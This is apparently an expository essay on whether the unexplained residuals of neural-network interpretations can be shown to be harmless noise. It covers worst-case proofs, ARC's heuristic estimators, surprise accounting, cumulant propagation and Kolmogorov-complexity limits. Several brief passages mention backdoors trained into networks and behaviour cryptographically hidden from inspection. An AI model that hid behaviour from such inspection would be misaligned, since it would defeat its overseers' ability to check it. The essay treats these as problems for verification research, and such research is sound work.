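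The two bounds based on row differences use a simple inequality. For a row $a$ multiplied by a table $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i - (aB)_j\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \max_{i,j}\big(B_{ki} - B_{kj}\big).$$

The absolute value signs prevent the terms from cancelling. If $a = (1, -1)$ and both rows of $B$ are $(0, 2)$, the true product is $(0, 0)$, so its entries don't differ, but the bound is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. The proof loses more of the cancellation with each further table it handles this way.

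A simplified case shows how fast the losses can grow. Multiply $k$ tables whose entries are all +1 or −1, with signs chosen at random and an inner width of $d$. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the paths from one end of the chain to the other. A path chooses one of $d$ positions at each of the $k - 1$ joins, so there are $d^{k-1}$ paths, and each contributes +1 or −1. If all the contributions had the same sign, the entry would be $d^{k-1}$. With random signs, they are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $d^{k-1}$ and the typical size of the entry is the square root of that:

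$$\frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{typical size}} = \frac{d^{\,k-1}}{\sqrt{d^{\,k-1}}} = d^{(k-1)/2}.$$

For $d = 32$ and $k = 4$, as in these networks, the worst case is 32,768 and the typical size is 181, so the ratio is also 181. The ratio would be about 6 million with ten tables of width 32, and about 260,000 with four tables of width 4,096.

A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries can't exclude the worst case, because tables with entries of the same sizes but only positive signs would produce it. To exclude it, the proof needs information about how the signs in one table relate to those in the next. If the signs are random, multiplying the tables may be the quickest way to get this information.

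In the real network, the bound of 97 is about 52 times the true value. The ratio is below 181 partly because the entries vary in size and many are close to zero, but it is still large enough to ruin the guarantee. Averaged over all 151 networks, the best sub-cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0.702 when the program multiplied out the attention table in full, 0.675 when it multiplied only some of the factors, and 0.316 when it multiplied none of them.

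Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and suspect it is common. They think there may often be no short, humanly understandable explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

### What a successful proof certifies

A proof of this kind certifies that a residual is harmless for one measure of performance on one set of inputs. This holds whether or not the residual has structure, because the worst case covers every residual in $R$, including one designed to cause mistakes. The proof can't show that a residual is independent, incompressible or indistinguishable from noise.

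This is still more than ablation tests on a sample can show. The cubic proof establishes that the network gets every list in particular groups right, so no rare mechanism can cause an error in those groups. However, an average guarantee of 0.9531 leaves about 790,000 lists uncertified. The networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average, but the proof doesn't show which of the uncertified lists the networks get right.

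Because the proofs divide the inputs into groups, researchers can also recalculate the guarantee for a different mixture of the same lists. If a user entered only lists from the uncertified groups, the guaranteed accuracy would be zero. Even with a guarantee about accuracy, the residual could change how confident the network is or which wrong answer it gives.

The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues left this gap for later research and expect that existing verification methods can close it.

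In this task, the correct answer is always the largest number, and researchers can list every valid input. It is much harder to say what a proof should establish for most uses of a language model, because nobody has a comparable definition of a correct reply to an arbitrary question.

### Does a weak guarantee reveal hidden structure?

Gross and colleagues take poor guarantees as a sign of gaps in understanding. This is reasonable, but the part researchers don't understand need not contain a mechanism. The bound of 2,732 depends only on the sizes of the four remainders. Shuffling the entries within each table doesn't change those sizes, so the bound would be exactly as bad for the shuffled tables used as random replacements, whose arrangement is random.

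The guarantee also depends heavily on the mathematical technique. One short proof that approximates the direct path guarantees an accuracy of 0.633. With a cruder bound on what the approximation leaves out, the guarantee falls to 0.00000338, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. Both proofs are about the same networks, so the difference comes from the bound and not from what the residual contains.

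Work on a different task shows that a failed proof can still be a useful warning. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how networks do this. One was that each neuron responds in the same way to all the rearrangements within certain sets, called cosets.

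Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed hypothesis, which also covers how a neuron's input and output weights are related and how the neurons work together. Their program tests this hypothesis by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. It then calculates how far the correct answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

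They trained 100 networks and obtained these results:

| | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New hypothesis | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset hypothesis | 0% | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 didn't work in the way they had proposed. In some of these, certain combinations of weights that the hypothesis requires were missing. The other 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7%, so the guarantees for the 45 exceptions must have averaged close to zero. Most of the low guarantees therefore reflected something the hypothesis had missed, although about ten networks fell short of 95% without a known reason.

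The coset hypothesis shows why failing to get a useful guarantee from an explanation doesn't refute it. The hypothesis describes individual neurons correctly, but it leaves many weights unspecified, so the program has to allow for their worst possible values. Wu and colleagues concluded that a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against one. They may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary when they turned the coset hypothesis into a proof.

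Ablation-style experiments had the opposite weakness. The evidence for the coset hypothesis had come from changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that couldn't be using the coset method, and the results still supported the hypothesis. Passing the experiments was therefore weak evidence that an explanation was right, though failing them might have shown that it was wrong.

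### Have later proofs solved the compounding problem?

Wu and colleagues largely avoided the problem of errors multiplying through a long chain of calculations, because their networks have one hidden layer and the calculation merges the tables of weights that come before it. Their hypothesis also gives the idealised network so much symmetry that the program can check it with a single run. The proofs are only about three times as fast as brute force on this small task, but their advantage would grow with the number of possible rearrangements.

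Yip, Agrawal and colleagues ran into another form of the problem in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Their networks add two numbers and wrap around at 59. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the MLP, a block of 512 neurons, but not how it works. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

They then bounded the error of this approximation without running the network on every input. A relative error of 1 would mean the bound is useless.

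| Frequency of the curve | Actual relative error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are useful but 11 to 16 times too large. Where rectangles overlap, the network counts some of the area twice, and where there is a gap next to the overlap, it misses some. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so their proof adds up the errors as if none of them cancelled. The difficulty is the same as with the product of tables, although here the errors belong to a sum. They found similar results in many of the 150 other networks they trained.

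The same networks contain a good example of a small residual that turned out to be a mechanism. According to an earlier account, the network's score for a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ is proportional to

$$\left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

added up over a few frequencies $k$. The second factor is largest for the correct answer, but the first is close to zero for some pairs of numbers, which should make the network unsure about them. Yet this formula fitted the scores less well ($R^2 = 0.86$) than one without the first factor ($R^2 = 0.98$), so something was compensating for the weakness.

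For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input, and it would have been easy to dismiss the rest as noise. But Yip and colleagues found that the second-largest frequency is almost always twice the main one. Its contribution to the score is proportional to

$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

When the first factor of the main formula is zero, $\cos(k(a-b))$ equals −1, so this contribution favours the correct answer exactly where the main mechanism is weakest. The fourth-largest frequencies showed no comparable pattern.

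Yip and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing the network's scores with formulas, without using their error bound. A pessimal ablation would have counted the small frequencies only as a possible source of mistakes, although they make the network more reliable. If a proof had succeeded anyway, it would have correctly certified that the residual does little harm to accuracy, and researchers might never have looked for the mechanism.

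Neither of these studies shows how to stop worst-case errors from building up across many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem. Larger models add interference between features, and nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees when features interfere. Research on guarantees for explanations continues. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, concerns the automated discovery of circuits with provable guarantees.

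Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case bounds. A proof must allow for every way the entries of the four remainders could line up, even if there is no reason to think they do. One could instead estimate what typically happens by assuming that they don't line up unless there is evidence that they do, but the estimate would not be a guarantee.

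## Can a lack of structure be assumed until some is found?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work of Gross and colleagues, doesn't expect worst-case proofs like theirs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes assuming that a network has no structure beyond what people have pointed out, estimating its behaviour on that basis, and revising the estimate when someone finds more structure. ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation.

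The case for this approach is that a lack of structure is usually very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. Mathematicians expect it anyway, because they know of no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others, and they would change their minds if someone found one. ARC makes the same point about hash functions and the way a gas spreads through a room. In each case, a simple argument from probability gives an answer that seems too hard to prove.

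Interpretability researchers already make this assumption. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and sends a strong signal to a later curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, researchers would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal. In practice, they assume no such neuron exists until they find one.

### Multiplying probabilities by default

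Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the assumption behind many of these arguments. If people know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they should provisionally multiply them:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A) \times P(B).$$

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, are an example. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x + 2$ is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one number in 85, giving about 1.2 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. But if $x$ is prime, $x + 2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and some smaller corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 1.6.

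There are actually four pairs, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009. Christiano, Neyman and Xu attribute such errors to "chance", because even a good estimate of an average will miss the count in a short interval.

The same reasoning fails worse when it is used to count pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. It predicts about 1.2 such pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 and, with probability 1, infinitely many overall, but 2 and 3 are the only pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for a relationship that nobody had noticed, so a high probability from a heuristic argument can't certify that a residual is noise.

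For the residual in Gross and colleagues' networks, assuming no structure still gives a much more accurate estimate than a worst-case bound does. In the network they studied most closely, assuming that the residual's entries are arranged at random underestimates its largest effect on attention by 29%, because the entries have some structure. One of the bounds that take less computation was about 52 times the true value.

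ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network's accuracy. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0.9531 on average, while the true accuracy was 0.9992. ARC says its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy, but its post doesn't give the figures.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on them. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and a proof that a quantity can't be negative should rule out a negative estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

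### Can an estimator predict its own errors?

A good estimator should make full use of the arguments it receives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) express this in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* as the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The true sum is 78, so a correct argument makes the estimate slightly worse. This can happen to any estimator, but a good one couldn't have predicted the direction of the change.

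Write $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ for the estimate of a quantity $Y$ based on a set of arguments $\Pi$. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose two properties. The first, iterated estimation, applies whenever $\Pi'$ is a part of $\Pi$:

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

This means that an estimator's prediction of its own estimate after receiving more arguments should equal its current estimate. In the example, that prediction is 90 before the estimator receives the first digit.

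The second property, error orthogonality, applies to any other quantity $X$ whenever $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are parts of $\Pi$:

$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \times G(X \mid \Pi_1) \mid \Pi_2\big) = 0.$$

The estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error in estimating $Y$ and any quantity $X$ it could already have estimated. Otherwise, it could improve its estimate of $Y$ by adding a multiple of its estimate of $X$.

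If $Y$ is a network's output and the estimate is a hypothesis's prediction, the error is the residual. In the earlier example, the residual equals the product of two features, French sentences and questions. A linear formula can't detect it, but an estimator given both features can compute their product, so error orthogonality would require the residual to be uncorrelated with the product too. SAEs don't meet even a linear version of this standard, since Engels and colleagues could linearly predict about half of the SAEs' error from the same activations.

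However, the estimator also estimates the correlation, using only the arguments it has been given. If none of them describes a pattern, the estimate can be zero even when the residual is full of structure. Error orthogonality would therefore show that the estimator has used the information it has, but not that the residual is noise.

It is also difficult to build an estimator around these properties. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own output and giving the required answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried requiring the error to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors on average over a known distribution of problems, as in ordinary regression. They ran into trouble in two fairly simple cases:

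- **Products of correlated variables.** For variables that follow bell curves with mean zero, the average product is a sum over every way of dividing them into pairs. Four variables give 3 terms, and 20 give 654,729,075. A quick estimate can add up some of the terms. To combine two such estimates by regression, one has to know how many terms they share. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Sampling can give an approximate answer, but their method can take exponentially long when the two estimates are almost the same.
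- **Permanents.** The permanent of a table of numbers is like its determinant, but with only plus signs. Regression can combine several rough estimates of it, but the result is sometimes negative even when no entry in the table is. A more natural way of combining them avoids this and fails the accuracy requirement.

The choice of distribution is also arbitrary, like the choice of a null model in a noise test. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues rejected this approach and said they had no satisfactory formal version of their principle.

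### Counting surprise in bits

Researchers also need a way to tell how much a heuristic explanation leaves out. ARC proposes "surprise accounting":

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation counts as 1 bit for each yes-or-no pattern it points out that could easily have been otherwise.

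ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
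| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so once someone notices that the final gate is an OR, the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 and the surprise falls to $256 \log_2(1/0.75) = 106.25$ bits.

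The NOT gates follow a pattern at 15 pairs of corresponding places in the two halves, which takes 15 bits to describe. If the other gates are random, this pattern gives the final gate's two inputs a correlation of −0.125. This makes them slightly less likely to both be FALSE, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. Together, the patterns mean that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

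In the third row of the table, 7 more bits explained all 91 bits that remained after the 15 patterns were noticed. A researcher might have mistaken those 91 bits for noise, because noticing the patterns reduced the total by only 0.08 bits.

In this case, the circuit's behaviour shows that the explanation is incomplete. If each output were independently TRUE with probability 0.78, the chance of 256 TRUEs would be about 1 in $2^{91}$. But researchers can make this comparison only for behaviour they can measure, so it won't help with a mechanism that acts on inputs nobody has tried.

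### When should researchers stop looking?

ARC suggests deciding when to stop searching by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC's researcher built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it. By the count in the table, this fixed 23 yes-or-no features of the circuit, including the final OR gate. The total surprise of the best explanation is also 23 bits, so there is probably nothing left to find.

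Nobody knows the corresponding number for a trained network. One could define it using the fraction of random weight settings that would perform as well as the trained ones. If that fraction were one in $2^{1000}$, training would have supplied 1,000 bits of optimisation. But researchers can't measure the fraction by trying random settings, because they would almost never find one that works.

The size of a network's weights sets an upper limit on how much optimisation training supplied, which can show that an explanation is incomplete but not that it is complete. The networks of Gross and colleagues have 8,320 weights of 32 bits each, so training can't have supplied more than 266,240 bits. Listing the right answer for each of the 16.8 million inputs takes about 100 million bits, so there must be a much better explanation than a list. But if an explanation has a total surprise of 50,000 bits,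 the limit can't show whether anything is missing. The explanation is complete if training supplied 50,000 bits of optimisation, but it still lacks a lot of structure if training supplied 5,000.

ARC expects it will have to build the explanation during training, partly to keep track of how training optimised the network. The explanation would then also cover any backdoor, a hidden behaviour someone deliberately trains into a network.

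The rule gives sensible results for memorised facts. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers. Each has a surprise of about 23 bits, so a table of all of them has a total surprise of about 23,000 bits. If no explanation has a lower total, ARC accepts the table as good enough. But if every number began with the same three digits, stating those digits once would add about 10 bits and remove about 10,000, so a researcher who stopped at the table would have missed this pattern.

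### Letting an opponent add structure

Another way to look for missing structure is to reward someone for finding it. Redwood proposed doing this to remedy leaks in causal scrubbing, by letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis. If the added details change the prediction, the original hypothesis probably left out something that matters.

This would expose the false hypothesis in the hash-guessing game. That hypothesis scored far above the real network because the test swapped EASY inputs with HARD ones. An opponent could add that the network treats the two modes differently. The test would then swap inputs only within a mode, and the score would fall to the real network's 0.25.

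But the method would miss the error in the network that outputs a sum plus 2. The false hypothesis says that the last number is irrelevant. An opponent could correctly add that it matters, but the prediction wouldn't change, because the average error is 2 either way. The opponent would have to ask for a different measure, such as the average squared error, which is 4 with the last number in place and 6 without it.

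An opponent can also make a good prediction worse by revealing only selected details. In the square-root example, an opponent could reveal only that the digits for √101 and √104 are 5 and 9. Both are correct, but they raise the estimate from 90 to 95, further from the true sum of 78. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues leave open how an estimator should treat such cherry-picked arguments. They hope surprise accounting will help people search for better arguments, because it penalizes an argument for every calculation it includes, but they don't expect it to prevent an estimator from being misled.

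If the prediction doesn't change, the opponent may not have looked in the right place. Redwood's researchers suspected that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method can do it efficiently in general. This is plausible. Suppose part of a network switches on only when the input solves a certain logic puzzle, and a hypothesis claims that this part never switches on. The claim is false exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could always detect such false claims could also tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

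### Competing with random sampling

For several years, ARC had no clear standard for a good heuristic estimate. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the standard is the most common way of estimating a network's average output, which is to run it on random inputs. The "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an estimator can always do at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure, if it receives a suitable explanation that is not much longer than the list of weights. In the time that $N$ runs of the network would take, its squared error should be no larger than

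$$\frac{\text{variance of the network's output}}{N}.$$

The full principle requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that an explanation can't succeed just by stating the average.

Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, so sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

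ARC doesn't assume that structure explains everything. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%. The cause could be structural, such as two parts of the circuit reading the same input. Or perhaps only the first ten input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That would need no further explanation, since a fair coin tossed 1,024 times often lands heads 49% of the time or less. In this case, the explanation should be that only ten bits matter, and the estimator should check the 1,024 combinations itself.

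Until someone explains a pattern in a network's outputs, assuming a lack of structure can give a much worse estimate than sampling. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that an estimator checks. Most people would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. ARC wants the estimator to count those hundred inputs but still assume an average of 0 for the rest, because it has no explanation for the pattern yet. ARC believes that a short explanation exists if the network really does always output 1.

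The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation. Suppose training consists of trying many random networks and keeping the one with the highest average output. The winner's average will be unusually high without any structure to explain it. Someone who watched the training can report that the network was selected this way, but the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. ARC considers this acceptable because it plans to produce the explanation alongside the network. But anyone who receives only the finished network and its explanation can't verify that report, so the explanation isn't a certificate in the way that a proof is.

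### Random networks

The principle now has good support for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights, made up only of layers of neurons. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output from its weights, when the inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve.

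Their method, called cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer with a limited set of statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order $K$ to track, and start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
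2. At each multiplication by a table of weights, calculate how the cumulants change.
3. At each layer of neurons, approximate the neurons' response with polynomials and use them to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

Leaving out the higher orders amounts to assuming that they contain no important structure. This is nearly right in a wide random network. With $n$ neurons in each layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider, so the method adjusts for them. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width.

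ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that for a fixed number of layers and small enough target errors, its best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers neurons with polynomial responses. In experiments with more common types of neuron and 256 neurons per layer, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the paper acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware.

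The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event, giving an estimate of zero. The method beat the alternatives they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

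The rare events in these experiments come from many small random effects that happen to add up, while a trained network could also contain a mechanism that detects one unusual input. The method's success with random networks is encouraging for anyone worried about mechanisms that act on one input in a million, but it is little evidence that the method would find one of that kind.

### Trained networks

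However, training can put structure into the cumulants that the method ignores. If the residual in the example of French sentences and questions is the product of the two features, every pair of the three quantities is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only averages and covariances would treat them as independent. Their connection first appears in the third-order cumulant of all three, which is 1. If the residual were the parity of five independent features, the connection would first appear at the sixth order. Tracking every cumulant of that order in a layer of 256 neurons would require hundreds of billions of numbers.

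ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which high-order cumulants matter, and to update that advice with every step of training. It compares its result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and expects trained networks to be much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but it had not fully solved even that case.

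Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network, with 8 neurons in each layer, to imitate a random one with 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stops being random as it learns. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. That requires deciding which part is random, which is the original question about the residual.

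One objection to the programme is that proofs and statistical estimates are too different to fit into a single theory, and that examples like the twin primes don't show otherwise. A possible reply is that a network's surprising behaviour can have either a statistical explanation or one that requires a proof. A circuit might output 1 more often than 0 because it has more OR gates than AND gates, or it might always output 1 because one of its parts checks cases of a theorem that happens to be true. Explaining such circuits fully would need both statistics and proof. This reply makes the goal more reasonable, but it doesn't show that a suitable estimator exists, and ARC's hope that every such coincidence has a reason is also a conjecture.

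An online summary, *ARC paper formalizing the presumption of independence*, notes that the 2022 paper that introduced cumulant propagation warned that the method can behave pathologically. For trained networks, ARC has suggested compressing the weights as far as possible and treating whatever can't be compressed as random, on the grounds that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also allow a shorter description of the weights.

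ARC later said that this doesn't work quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the result, while the weights look random and resist compression.

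## Could any test rule out every kind of structure?

A researcher can prove that a residual has structure by producing a formula that predicts it, or a program that prints it and is shorter than the residual itself. Anyone can then check the result. Proving that the residual has no structure is harder, because the researcher would have to rule out every such formula and program, including those nobody has thought of. How far this is possible depends on which descriptions count as structure.

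### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. Changing the programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator from one language to another. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

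A counting argument shows why. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. To shorten one of them by more than $c$ bits, one needs a program of at most $n - c - 1$ bits, and the number of such programs is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-c-1} = 2^{\,n-c} - 1.$$

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^c$ can be shortened by more than $c$ bits. For $c = 20$, that is fewer than one in a million. Nearly all strings are therefore close to incompressible.

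It is much harder to show that a particular string is one of them. Any successful compression gives an upper limit on $K(x)$, but proving a lower limit requires ruling out all shorter programs. Running them all doesn't work, because some never stop and no general method can identify those.

No cleverer method can calculate $K(x)$ for every string either. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above two million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print a string of that complexity.

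### What no formal theory can prove

Looking for a proof about one particular residual, instead of a general method, also fails. In 1974, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any formal theory that proves only true statements, there is a limit $L$ such that the theory can't prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$.

The argument is similar. A program can go through all the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "$K(x) > L$", and print that $x$. If the part that generates and checks proofs takes 5,000 bits (a made-up figure) and $L$ is 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write down, the whole program is 5,014 bits long. If it ever found a proof that some $x$ needs more than 10,000 bits, it would print that $x$ using only 5,014, so the proved statement would be false. The theory proves only true statements, so no such proof exists.

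Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, but the weights of even the small networks that Gross and colleagues studied take up 266,240 bits. If a residual in such weights is incompressible, nobody can prove it.

Chaitin's theorem matters for the part of the weights that the hypothesis doesn't explain. A large table of outputs is compressible in any case, since the weights and the hypothesis determine it.

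The theorem is also compatible with several useful claims. Researchers can still prove that a residual is harmless, as Gross and colleagues did for some groups of inputs. If researchers replace a residual with coin tosses, they can say that the new values are almost certainly incompressible, because the counting argument applies to the tosses. Their confidence comes from knowing how they produced the values, not from examining them.

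Researchers could also consider only programs that finish within a set number of steps. They could then run every program shorter than the residual and check whether any prints it. This search takes a finite time, but a 1,000-bit residual would require trying about $2^{1000}$ programs.

A short proof might avoid this search, but some evidence suggests that it often can't. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) considers generators that expand a short string, called a seed, into a longer one. If the output is 100 bits longer than the seed, at most one in $2^{100}$ strings of that length is an output. A randomly chosen string is therefore almost certainly not an output, but this doesn't prove that the particular string chosen isn't one.

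Ren and colleagues assume that demi-bits generators exist. For these generators, any efficient checker that certifies a noticeable share of random strings as "not an output" will also certify some real outputs by mistake. For any given proof system, they combine a demi-bits generator with a hash function to construct a new generator for which no string has a short proof, in that system, that it isn't an output.

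So even the claim that a residual did not come from a particular generator, which excludes only one kind of structure, can be true but have no short proof. However, this result assumes that demi-bits generators exist, which *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness* (2023) notes is an open question.

### Short descriptions that look random

Since nobody can exclude all descriptions, a weaker goal is to show that a residual passes every test that anyone could afford to run. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. A pseudorandom generator $G$ turns a short random seed $s$ into a long string, and every efficient test $D$ must give almost the same results on its output as on a truly random string $u$ of the same length:

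$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\big| \text{ is negligible.}$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. The seed and the generator's program together form a very short description of the output. A test could in principle recognise the output by trying every seed, but there are about $10^{77}$ of them. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take more than $10^{51}$ years. If the generator is secure, no practical test does noticeably better.

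Finzi and colleagues explain that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient method can predict the next bit of its output noticeably better than guessing. If a formula fails to predict a residual, the residual could therefore be noise or the output of a short program.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if one-way functions exist, which modern cryptography assumes. People use such generators all the time. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a widely used machine learning library, produces random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

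They also propose a way to separate structure from noise for an observer with limited computing power. Among programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The program's length measures the structure, which they call epiplexity, and the number of bits still needed to specify the data measures the noise. They prove that an efficient observer sees almost pure noise in the output of a pseudorandom generator. In the example, the noise would be about a billion bits, although an observer with unlimited time would need only the 256-bit seed and the program.

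This means a residual can be compressible and still be indistinguishable from noise. Compressibility also isn't quite what interpretability researchers care about. For example, a residual consisting of starting weights that JAX generated and training never changed has a very short description, but it contains no mechanism that the network learned.

If a network itself computes a pseudorandom residual, its weights must contain the generator and the seed, so someone who reads the weights might find them. But cryptographers have shown that someone can hide behaviour in a network so that efficient inspection does not reveal it, as Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) mention in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

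### Does an outrageous coincidence always have a reason?

These results show that structure can go undetected, but not that it usually does. ARC conjectures that if a computation does something that would be extraordinarily unlikely by chance, it has structure that someone could point out. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

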